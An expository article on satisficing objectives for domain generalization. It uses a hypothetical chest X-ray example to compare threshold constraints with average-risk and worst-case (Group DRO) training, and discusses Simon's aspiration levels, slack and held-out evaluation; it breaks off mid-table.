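# Satisficing objectives for domain generalization: requiring acceptable performance on every domain

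## Domains, losses and the idea of a good-enough model

In domain generalization, a branch of machine learning, a developer trains one model on data from several sources, called domains, and the model is then used on a new domain that supplied no training data. The domains might be hospitals or camera sites.

Ordinary training assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Wang, Lan and colleagues note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, that this assumption often fails, and performance tends to drop when it does. Their example is an image classifier that is trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs. Collecting training data from every possible source would solve the problem but is usually too expensive.

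When there are several domains, the developer has to decide what counts as a good model. The usual criterion is a low average loss, and the main alternative is a low loss on the worst domain. With a satisficing objective, the developer instead sets a maximum acceptable loss and accepts any model that stays at or below it on every domain. The term "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", comes from the study of human decisions, where people still debate whether settling for "good enough" ever does more than save effort.

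### Domains and domain risk

A hypothetical company builds a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. It has labelled images from three hospitals, A, B and C, and it sells the model to a fourth, D. A and B use scanners from different makers. C treats mostly elderly patients, and its radiologists write "pneumonia" on borderline images that the doctors at A would call clear.

Each hospital has its own joint distribution of images *x* and labels *y*, which describes which images turn up, how often, and with which labels. That distribution is the domain. Some researchers call it an "environment", or a "group" when the domain is a subpopulation, such as patients over eighty. A, B and C are the training domains, and D is an unseen domain. If the company could look at images from D during training, it would face an easier problem called domain adaptation.

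A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction. The simplest version gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The domain risk of a model *h* on domain *d* is its expected loss over everything that domain could produce:

$$R_d(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain *d*. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_d$ is just the error rate at hospital *d*.

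Wang and colleagues define the field's aim as the lowest possible risk on the unseen domain. Developers can't minimise that risk directly because they have no data from D at training time, so they minimise a stand-in computed from A, B and C.

Developers also have to estimate a model's loss at each hospital. A model can do well on its training images partly because it has fitted details peculiar to them, so its training loss is usually lower than its loss on new images from the same hospital. Developers therefore hold some images back and measure the error on those. The measured error still depends partly on chance. A model that errs on 9% of 400 held-back images could easily have a true error rate of 11%.

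Hospital D adds a different kind of gap, because more images from A, B and C don't make D any more like them. One way to analyze this gap is to assume that hospitals, too, are random draws from a larger population. Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues report a bound, for one family of two-class classifiers, on the distance between a model's estimated average risk and its true average risk over all possible domains. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of images per domain grows. The rest shrinks only as the number of domains grows, in proportion to one over its square root, so more X-rays from the same three hospitals would not reduce that part.

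### Three requests

Suppose the model errs on 4% of patients at A, 6% at B and 14% at C. Whether these error rates are good depends on what the developer asked for.

Average-risk training looks for the model with the lowest mean risk over the *M* training domains:

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M} R_d(h)$$

The model in the example scores 8%. In the usual version, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the developer pools all the images and minimises their mean loss, so a hospital with ten times as many images gets ten times the weight. The formula applies when every hospital supplies the same number of images.

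Worst-case training, also known as minimax training, looks only at the highest domain risk:

$$\min_h \; \max_{d} \; R_d(h)$$

The example now scores 14%, and improvements at A or B don't change that score until C improves. The standard algorithm for this objective is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO).

The satisficing request contains no score to push down. It sets a threshold τ, the highest loss that counts as acceptable, and applies it everywhere:

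$$\text{find } h \text{ such that } R_d(h) \le \tau \text{ for every } d = 1, \dots, M$$

The example model fails with τ at 10% because its error rate at hospital C is too high, however well it does at hospital A, but it passes with τ at 15%. A model that errs on 1% of patients at all three hospitals would also pass, and the threshold alone gives no reason to prefer it to the first model.

Hospitals tend to talk about minimum performance, such as at least 90% of X-rays read correctly, rather than maximum loss. The two are equivalent, since "at least 90% right" means "at most 10% wrong", or τ = 0.10. The conversion takes a little more care with the smooth losses that developers use in training, because these also depend on the probability that the model gives to each label. When a two-class model is wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of one half or less, so its logarithmic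 loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. A mean log loss of at most 0.069 at a hospital therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 10% there. The converse doesn't hold, because a model can be right 95% of the time and still have a mean log loss above 0.069 if it gives the correct label a tiny probability in the other 5% of cases.

Some vocabulary from optimisation helps from here on. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet; the objective is the quantity to push as low (or as high) as possible. A model that meets all the constraints is feasible. Average-risk and worst-case training both put the domain risks in the objective. A threshold moves them into the constraints, which leaves the objective vacant, and the developer can fill it with a second goal *G*, such as a short running time or a low average loss:

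$$\min_h \; G(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_d(h) \le \tau \text{ for every } d$$

### Simon's aspiration level

In 1955 the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a replacement for the "economic man" of textbook theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic man knows his options, can work out the consequences of each and ranks all the consequences on one scale. Simon began with the standard rules for such a chooser. One rule is to assume that every option will turn out as badly as it can, and to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Another is to maximise the expected value, given a probability for each outcome. If domains replace outcomes, the first rule becomes worst-case training and the second becomes average-risk training.

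Simon objected that the rules demand too much, because he saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do these computations, or could. He proposed starting instead from a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a man selling his house might count any offer of at least 15,000 dollars as satisfactory. Psychologists call this threshold the aspiration level. Simon himself raised the obvious objection that offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars would both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer the 25,000. One of his answers was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

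In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the seller to set each day. It equals the amount the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. But calculating it requires almost complete knowledge of how future offers will be distributed. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the bids and adjusts.

Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. For two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he could reduce the number of lines to examine in each position to fewer than 100.

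Besides effort, Simon had a second reason, which matters more for domain generalization. Some goals have no common scale. A person comparing two jobs cares about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and may have no rate at which to trade one for another. A committee has a similar problem because its members may prefer different things. Simon proposed writing the pay-off as a list of components, V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on, and setting a minimum k<sub>i</sub> for each. An option is satisfactory when V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for all *i*.

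He applied the same method to uncertainty. If an option has *n* possible consequences, he treated their pay-offs as *n* components and required each to reach the same minimum *k*, so *k* is a guaranteed pay-off. If the consequences are hospitals and the pay-off is the negative of the loss, this requirement becomes $R_d(h) \le \tau$ for every hospital *d*, with τ = −*k*. The developer doesn't need to assign probabilities to the hospitals or weigh errors at one against errors at another.

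Simon also treated a good-enough objective as a constraint. He wrote that in linear programming, testing whether a plan is feasible is a different computation from finding the best plan. For example, a mobilisation plan is feasible if it requires no more workers or steel than the country has. If the planner wants only a pay-off above a given amount, that requirement becomes another inequality, and the planner can accept any plan that satisfies all the inequalities without checking whether a better one exists.

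Nothing guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon thought that repeated experience would resolve much of this. People raise their aspiration level when they find satisfactory options easily and lower it when they don't. They can also consider options they had left out, and more persistent people do this more. A developer who finds no feasible model can do roughly the same by accepting a higher τ or trying a richer class of models.

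Simon's 1955 paper does not use the word "satisfice". He introduced it in a 1956 companion article, where he shifted his focus from the chooser to the environment and concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise.

### A cheap substitute or a different goal

One interpretation of satisficing is that people settle for good enough only because the best is beyond them. Simon encouraged this interpretation with his later remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". If so, a chooser with unlimited time and computing power would not need a threshold. According to *Two Views of Satisficing* (Slote, 2004), many economists and philosophers hold that satisficing makes sense only as a means to some larger optimum, or where maximising is impossible. Slote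 concedes that the alternative, that satisficing can be rational in its own right, is "decidedly the minority view".

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing and optimising as stopping rules. Suppose a customer walks down a cafeteria line. If she satisfices, she takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. If she optimises, she keeps looking until she has seen everything, runs out of time, or judges that looking further isn't worthwhile. She may choose the same meal either way, but for different reasons, so Schmidtz denies that either rule reduces to the other. He is more doubtful about satisficing when the chooser already has all the options ranked in front of her, since she seems to have no reason to take anything but the best one.

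A developer who uses a threshold has to justify settling for a good-enough model. Saving computation can't be the justification, because finding a model that stays under a limit at every hospital may well take more computation than minimising an average. A better justification is that the models have no clear overall ranking. One does better at hospital A and another at hospital C, and to call either better overall, somebody must decide how many extra errors at C an avoided error at A is worth. A threshold spares the developer that decision, but the developer must choose τ instead. Richardson (2004), in *Satisficing*, is unimpressed by this kind of defence, calling it true but relatively banal that people must trade off values with no common measure. That may be true, but an average still hides the trade-off between hospitals.

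Animal behaviour gives another reason to treat satisficing as a goal of its own. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) cite foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of their needs, and reliable ones when it exceeds them. An animal that simply maximised its average intake would have no reason to switch. Their own simulations concern choices between actions with unknown rewards, as with slot machines. They note that satisficing and optimising coincide in this setting when the aspiration level lies between the best option and the second best, because only the best one passes. How far the two goals differ therefore depends on how strict the level is.

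Satisficing objectives for domain generalization treat "good enough everywhere" as the goal itself. The threshold expresses what the developer wants from each domain, so a faster computer would not make it redundant. Optimising a second goal *G* subject to these thresholds is mathematically ordinary constrained optimisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar practice in machine learning, where a developer maximises a classifier's accuracy but sets aspiration levels for its false positive rate, coverage and runtime. In satisficing domain generalization, the aspiration levels apply to the domains. Simon also influenced robust satisficing, a separate line of work in operations research that *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2023) connects to his 1955 paper. Robust satisficing sets a single target on reference data and limits how fast results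 may fall short of it as the data change.

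## How a threshold on every domain differs from an average and from a worst case

Suppose the X-ray company has trained three models, and hospitals A, B and C each supplied the same number of images. The losses are error rates.

| Model | A | B | C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.40 |
| M2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.27 |
| M3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.173 | 0.30 |

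Average-risk training selects M1, which is nearly perfect at A and B and misreads two in five X-rays at C. Worst-case training selects M2. If the company sets a threshold of 0.30 on every domain, M1 fails and M2 and M3 pass. The company can then choose M3, which has the lower average risk of the two.

Minimizing either the average loss or the worst-case loss would not select M3. Replacing M3 with M1 would lower the loss by 0.08 at A and 0.09 at B and raise it by 0.10 at C. The average would fall because the two reductions add up to more than the increase. Replacing M3 with M2 would lower the loss by 0.03 at C and raise it by 0.17 at A and 0.15 at B. The worst-case loss would fall, so M2 is better by that objective despite the larger increases at A and B. With a threshold of 0.30 on every domain, the company can't switch to M1 because the loss at C would exceed the limit, and it doesn't need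 to switch to M2 because M3's loss at C is already within it.

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, note that in a weighted sum of losses, a gain on one requirement can offset a violation of another. A constraint prevents this. An average can hide large failures. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a model with an average error of 0.25 might be perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong about every example in the rest.

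M2 has the same loss on every domain, but worst-case training doesn't require this. A model with losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.26 would beat M2 on the worst-case objective. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) compared worst-case training with equalizing error rates on COMPAS, a set of Florida arrest records used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The worst-case model had error rates between 0.295 and about 0.325 across groups defined by race and sex. Forcing the error rates to be equal raised them to between 0.38 and 0.39 for every group.

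### The lowest attainable threshold

How strict can the company be? A model meets the threshold τ on every domain exactly when its worst domain risk is at most τ. The smallest τ that any model can meet is therefore the lowest worst-case risk in the class:

$$\tau^* = \min_h \max_d R_d(h)$$

Let τ\* be the lowest worst-domain risk that any model attains. The model that attains it is feasible if τ is at least τ\*. No model is feasible if τ is below τ\*, because every model has a risk of at least τ\* on some domain. This assumes that some model attains the minimum, which is always true for a finite set of models. In the example, τ\* is 0.27.

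When τ equals τ\*, the feasible models are exactly the minimax models, because a feasible model's worst risk is at most τ\* and no model's worst risk is lower. Worst-case training is therefore the same as setting the strictest threshold that some model can meet. A satisficing developer can set a looser one. Dwork and colleagues ask for a model whose error is "reasonably low—though not necessarily minimal" on all domains. They define τ\* over the whole population of domains, including those the developer never sees. The value for the training domains alone is the same or lower, so a threshold that the company can meet at A, B and C may be unattainable once D is added.

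### Ties at the strictest threshold

Several models may meet the threshold even at τ\*. Suppose the company has two more models, M4 with losses of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.27, and M5 with losses of 0.05, 0.26 and 0.27. Both have the same worst loss as M2, so the worst-case objective ranks all three equally, even though M4 and M5 do better than M2 at A and at B.

Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the model with the lowest average, which here is M5 (0.193, against 0.230 for M4). In a second paper, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), they ask why a developer who cares about the worst-off group should stop caring about disadvantage once one group's error is settled. They propose a lexicographic rule instead, under which the developer minimises the highest loss, then minimises the second highest among the remaining models, and so on, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter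 and then their second. This rule selects M4, whose second-highest loss is 0.22, compared with 0.26 for M5.

The rule is fragile, though, when developers have to estimate losses from data. Diana and colleagues show this with three groups and two models, whose losses are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, for a tiny α, (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5). The developer can also mix the models by picking one at random for each prediction, which gives a weighted average of their losses. The exact lexicographic answer is the first model alone, because any use of the second raises the highest loss. But if the developer overestimates the lowest attainable value of the highest loss by α, an equal mixture becomes admissible, with losses of (0.5 + α, 0.25, 0.25). The rule selects this mixture because it has the smallest second-highest loss available, and the third-highest loss rises from 0 to 0.25. Since α can be arbitrarily small,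 so can the error that causes this. The paper therefore proposes a looser definition, under which a model passes if it satisfies the rule for some set of small errors in the steps.

### Above the minimum, a second objective has to choose

With the original three models and a threshold of 0.30, M2 and M3 are both acceptable and the threshold can't separate them. Something else must, or the choice is left to whatever the training software happens to find first. If the second objective is the lowest average, the company gets a different model as it loosens the threshold:

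| Threshold τ | Feasible models | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.27 | none | none |
| 0.27 up to 0.30 | M2 | M2 |
| 0.30 up to 0.40 | M2, M3 | M3 |
| 0.40 and above | M1, M2, M3 | M1 |

(Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end.)

The result in the last row holds generally. The average-risk model has the lowest average of all the models in the class, so once τ reaches that model's worst-domain loss, the thresholds have no effect and the company gets the same model as in ordinary training. Diana and colleagues therefore search only between the minimax loss and the worst-group loss of the average-risk model, and treat the second as the highest limit anyone would want to accept. For the X-ray company, the useful range runs from 0.27 to just under 0.40.

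Mixing models gives losses between those in the rows. If the company reads half of the X-rays with M2 and half with M3, chosen at random, its expected losses are 0.185, 0.195 and 0.285. This mixture meets a threshold of 0.285 with an average of 0.222, compared with 0.27 for M2 alone. A company might not want to choose the model for a patient's X-ray at random, but mixtures keep the best average from jumping suddenly as the threshold tightens. When the threshold tightens from 0.30 to 0.299, the best average rises only from 0.173 to 0.177.

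The first relaxation of the threshold lowers the average most. Raising the threshold from 0.27 to 0.30 lowers the average by nearly 0.10, and raising it by a further 0.10 lowers the average by just 0.023. Diana and colleagues found the same bowed curve in data about violent crime in American communities. This shape is the main practical argument for not insisting on the minimax model, because accepting slightly worse performance on the worst domain may greatly improve performance elsewhere. The size of the improvement depends on the data, and in some cases there may be almost none.

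For some measures of loss, the minimax model is useless. Suppose the developer in the COMPAS task cares about false positives, people wrongly predicted to reoffend. A model that always predicts "will not reoffend" has no false positives in any group, so it is a minimax model, but it is wrong about 44% of people. The model with the lowest overall error has a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. When Diana and colleagues limited the false positive rate to 5% in every group, they got an overall error of 39%. These figures describe the trade-offs available on the training data and may not hold for new people.

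The second objective need not be the average. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, use a penalty meant to improve performance on new domains, such as a penalty on differences between the training domains' statistics. Most methods add such a penalty to the average loss and minimise the sum. Sener and Koltun suspected that this raises the loss on the training domains by enough to outweigh the penalty's benefit. One such method, CORAL, had a smaller performance gap between training and new domains than minimising the average loss alone on seven of the nine problems in WILDS, a benchmark built from real changes between domains. But it performed worse on the new domains in seven of the nine.

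They put the average loss in the constraint and the penalty in the objective. At each training step, they consider only updates close enough to the one that average-risk training would make, and take the one with the lowest penalty. The permitted distance shrinks as training goes on. They call the method Satisficing Domain Generalization, after Simon, but they judge whether a step is "good enough" by its effect on the average loss, and set no limit on the loss at any one hospital. If we could choose only from our three models, requiring the lowest average loss would leave only M1, whatever its penalty. Their method has more options because large neural networks usually have many different solutions with about the same average loss.

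### When no model meets the threshold

Suppose the hospitals insist on an error rate of at most 0.25. None of the three models qualifies. If the company has to deliver one of them anyway, it must decide how to miss the target. The usual device is slack, an amount $s_d \ge 0$ by which the company relaxes the threshold on domain *d*:

$$R_d(h) \le \tau + s_d \text{ for every } d$$

The company then looks for the model that needs the least slack, which can be defined in several ways. At τ = 0.25, the models compare as follows.

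| Model | Slack at A, B, C | Total | Largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0, 0, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| M2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| M3 | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The smallest total selects M3. The smallest maximum and the smallest sum of squares both select M2.

Minimising the total slack tends to concentrate violations on a few domains. Each 0.01 of slack adds the same amount to the total wherever it falls, so spreading it around doesn't lower the total. In a worked example for the textbook *Convex Optimization*, Mutapcic (2006) takes 150 inequalities in ten variables that can't all hold at once, and minimises the total violation to find a point that breaks only a few of them. Boero and colleagues penalise total slack for a similar reason, because they want to change the original problem only where necessary. Minimising the sum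 of squared slacks tends to spread violations across domains, because a slack of 0.06 on one domain adds three times as much to that sum as slacks of 0.02 on three domains.

Worst-case and average-risk training are both special cases of minimising slack. For any threshold τ below τ\*, a model's largest slack is its worst loss minus τ, so minimising the largest slack is equivalent to worst-case training. At τ = 0 all loss counts as slack, so minimising total slack is equivalent to average-risk training. Between 0 and τ\*, any of the three models can have the smallest total slack. At τ = 0.26 it is M2, with a total of 0.03 against 0.04 for M3, and below 0.06 it is M1.

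Usually the company also cares about its second objective, so it has to choose a weight for slack. Say it minimises the average loss plus γ times the total slack, with τ still at 0.25. M1 is best while γ is below about 0.23, and M3 is best above that. M2 is never best, because M3 has both a lower average loss and a lower total slack. If the company penalises the largest slack instead of the total, M2 is best once γ exceeds about 3.2, so the form of the penalty affects which models can ever be best.

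Researchers who let the training procedure choose the slack face the same decision. In resilient constrained learning, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) summarises it, the developer adds a convex penalty on slack, such as its squared size, to the objective. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) derives that the relaxation stops where a little more slack would improve the original objective by exactly as much as it would increase the penalty. With a squared penalty, the constraints that worsen the original objective most when enforced get the most slack. This is efficient, but in the X-ray example the hospital with the most difficult patients could well get the weakest guarantee.

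The company has to judge which form is right, because it can't calculate the answer. With M3, A and B meet the limit and C misses it by 0.05. With M2, all three miss it by 0.02. If every hospital over the limit has to pay a second radiologist to check all its images, M3 is the better choice, since only C would have to pay. M2 is better if the hospitals have agreed that none of them should carry the shortfall alone. The company could also give C a looser limit from the start, but that would require the same judgement earlier.

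### The case against thresholds

An obvious objection to a threshold is that τ is arbitrary. Moving it from 0.30 to 0.29 replaces M3 with M2 and, without mixtures, raises the average loss by more than half, so the company can't justify using M3 without justifying the limit of 0.30. Choosing a sensible value before training is also hard. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which limits forecasting errors at different points in the future, notes that the effect of tightening or relaxing a limit depends on the models, the data and the training algorithm in ways that are hard to predict. Someone also has to decide what the limit applies to, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes about minimum standards for groups. For example, a limit on the overall error rate treats missed pneumonia and false alarms alike, though a hospital might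 care far more about missed pneumonia.

The threshold τ can come from a requirement that exists independently of the models. A hospital may refuse any system that makes more errors than its own radiologists, or a contract may require at least 70% correct readings at every site. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) defends minimum rates for groups on these grounds. Using a standard census data set, it compares two minimum rates at which men and women receive a favourable decision. The higher rate gives parity between them, and the lower one keeps more accuracy. The paper argues that mathematics cannot settle which is preferable, and that the people involved should discuss what level of harm is acceptable.

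This reply works only when there is such a requirement. If a company plots the whole curve, decides it prefers M3 and then announces a threshold of 0.30, the threshold adds no justification for choosing M3. Choosing this way is fine, since Simon's seller also adjusted his price after seeing the bids.

The other complaint is that a threshold alone gives no credit for doing better than required, but the second objective can reward this. If the second objective is the average, lowering the loss at A from 0.10 to 0.05 makes M3 a better model even though A was already far below the limit. The company also gains nothing by making performance worse on a strong domain, as it could if the requirement were equal performance. In the census data, enforcing parity steadily lowered the rate of favourable decisions for the advantaged group. With a minimum rate, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until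 the two were level, and then both rose together.

The remaining complaint concerns the weakest domain. Once C is within its limit, an improvement there counts for no more than the same improvement at A, and when the two compete, the company will often let C's loss rise to the threshold. M3 has a loss of exactly 0.30 at C, so patients there get only the minimum acceptable performance. A company that finds this unacceptable can tighten τ, or it can minimise the worst loss among models whose average loss is at most, say, 0.20. The second option also selects M3 in the example, but the limit now applies to the average, so C no longer has any guarantee.

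## Worst-case training and its two weaknesses, 2019 to 2026

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave Group DRO, the standard algorithm for worst-case training, its usual form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They also found a serious weakness in it. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly in every domain, so the worst training loss is close to zero whichever objective the developer chose. A second problem arises when one domain has much noisier labels than the others, because its loss is then high under any model. Worst-case training concentrates on that domain and may neglect others where a better model would help. Both problems also affect thresholds.

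### How Group DRO works

Group DRO gives each training domain *d* a weight $q_d$, and the weights sum to one. In each round, the algorithm measures the current model's loss $L_d$ on data from each domain and updates the weights:

$$q_d \leftarrow \frac{q_d\, e^{\eta L_d}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}$$

The step size η controls how fast the domain weights $q_d$ change. The algorithm then takes a small gradient step on the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_d q_d L_d$, and repeats.

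Suppose the X-ray company's current model has the same losses as M3, 0.10 at hospital A, 0.12 at B and 0.30 at C. With equal starting weights and η = 1, one round moves the weights to about 31%, 31% and 38%. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, C would have 77% of the weight. In practice, C's loss falls as its weight grows, until another hospital becomes the worst or the model can't improve at C. The weights depend only on how the losses compare, so Group DRO would keep shifting weight to C even if the company considered a loss of 0.30 acceptable there. The multipliers used with thresholds, by contrast, shrink once a domain is safely within its limit.

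Sagawa and colleagues update the group weights and the model on small random batches, which takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and they found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they proved that the model's parameters, averaged over *T* steps, approach the worst-case optimum at a rate proportional to 1/√*T*. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

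With convex losses, training with some fixed set of weights solves the worst-case problem, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the problem directly. Such weights may not exist when the losses are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

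### Near-zero training loss on every group

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets in which a superficial feature usually predicts the label. For Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can use them to predict the label instead of comparing the sentences.

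Each combination of label and superficial feature forms a group. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, for average-risk training and then for Group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not helpful |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

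With standard settings, average-risk training and Group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. A model with zero loss everywhere is optimal for both the average and the worst case, so Group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO did no better than average-risk training here. That fits CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO gained 17 percentage points with these settings.

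Regularisation, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping, prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the two objectives give up accuracy on different examples. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-risk training got only 36% of its worst group's *training* images right, against 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularisation also brought test accuracy closer to training accuracy, so Group DRO's good training results carried over to new images.

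The bottom rows of the table overstate Group DRO's advantage, because nobody would choose those settings for average-risk training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, average-risk training had worst-group accuracies of 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% on the three datasets, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for Group DRO. These gains are still large, though average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling every group equally often came close to Group DRO on the two image datasets but did worse than average-risk training on MultiNLI.

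### Checking a threshold on held-out data

A network with almost no training loss meets practically any threshold on that loss. If the X-ray company requires a training loss of at most 0.10 at every hospital, a large enough network will meet the requirement without special effort, but may still misread 40% of new images from one hospital. A threshold on training loss is therefore useful only if something else stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Even then, the company has to check the threshold on images it held back from training.

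Sagawa and colleagues also tried correcting the training loss, because small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They added $C/\sqrt{n_d}$ to each group's loss, where $n_d$ is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that they tuned. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When *C* was too large, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

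The same correction works for a threshold if the company lowers the training limit to $\tau - C/\sqrt{n_d}$. With $\tau = 0.30$ and $C = 2$, a hospital with 10,000 images would get a training limit of 0.28, and one with 400 images would get 0.20. The correction is only a rule of thumb, so it doesn't replace the held-out check.

Held-out checks are least reliable for rare groups, where they are most needed. Suppose the company has 20 held-out images of a rare type, and a model misreads 20% of such images in the long run. It would still have about a one in five chance of making at most two mistakes on the 20 images and so passing a 10% threshold. If the company tries ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%.

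*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found this problem in practice. It compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a misleading feature, using small datasets and leaving the misleading correlation in the validation data, which developers use to choose between models and settings. Earlier evaluations had often used validation sets with plenty of examples from rare groups. Delzer and Bender concluded that without such validation sets, choosing a model or its settings became unreliable.

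In Delzer and Bender's comparison, methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and the other baseline without explanations. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images to break the misleading correlation. The results are limited evidence about Group DRO because it was applied to a model that had already learned the misleading feature, although developers normally use it from the start, and because Bender had helped develop Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

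The older evidence on new domains is not encouraging either. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks on which they compared Group DRO and other methods with carefully tuned average-risk training. Delzer and Bender describe the results of such standardised comparisons as mixed, and say that average-risk training sometimes matches or beats the newer methods. This doesn't contradict the large gains on Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues tested on new images from the same groups they had trained on, not on a new domain.

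### Mixtures of the training domains

Group DRO does give a guarantee for some new domains. Suppose half of hospital D's patients resemble A's, a fifth resemble B's and the rest resemble C's, so that D's distribution is a mixture of the three. M3's loss at D is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.164. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so for any mixture *Q* with weights $q_d$:

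$$R_Q(h) = \sum_d q_d R_d(h) \le \max_d R_d(h)$$

A model that meets a common loss threshold at hospitals A, B and C also meets it on every mixture of their patients. Worst-case training gives the lowest such threshold. But the guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of familiar patients, so it does not extend to a hospital with a new scanner.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example of how badly a classifier can perform on a domain that is not a mixture of the training domains. The example has two training domains, one new domain and three classifiers with the following error rates.

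| Classifier | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses a stable consequence of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The unstable feature was informative in both training domains but no better than chance in the new one. Average-risk and worst-case training would both select the first classifier. A threshold of 5% on both training domains would admit the first and the third, but minimizing average loss as the second objective would again select the first. Held-back data from the training domains wouldn't reveal the problem. Jalaldoust and colleagues bound the error on the new domain using assumptions about which causal mechanisms stay the same. If the developer can defend such assumptions, a second objective based on them would be more useful here than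 minimizing average loss.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which the guarantee extends somewhat further. The task is to predict a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, and the inputs have the same distribution in every domain. If the correct average prediction in a new domain is a mixture of those in the training domains, and all the domains are equally noisy, the loss in the new domain is still no higher than the highest training loss. If the noise differs, this bound can fail for squared error, because the new domain may be noisier. The bound still holds if the developer first subtracts the part of the loss that no model could avoid.

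### When the noisiest domain dominates

Raw losses are also hard to compare between training domains. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer must predict both with the same constant, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

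The two distributions have averages of 0.1 and 0.5. Predictions for the second are poor whatever the developer does, since even the ideal constant, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. This weakens the case for predicting 0.3, which otherwise looks like a sensible compromise.

| Prediction | Loss on first | Loss on second | Worst loss | Regret on first | Regret on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
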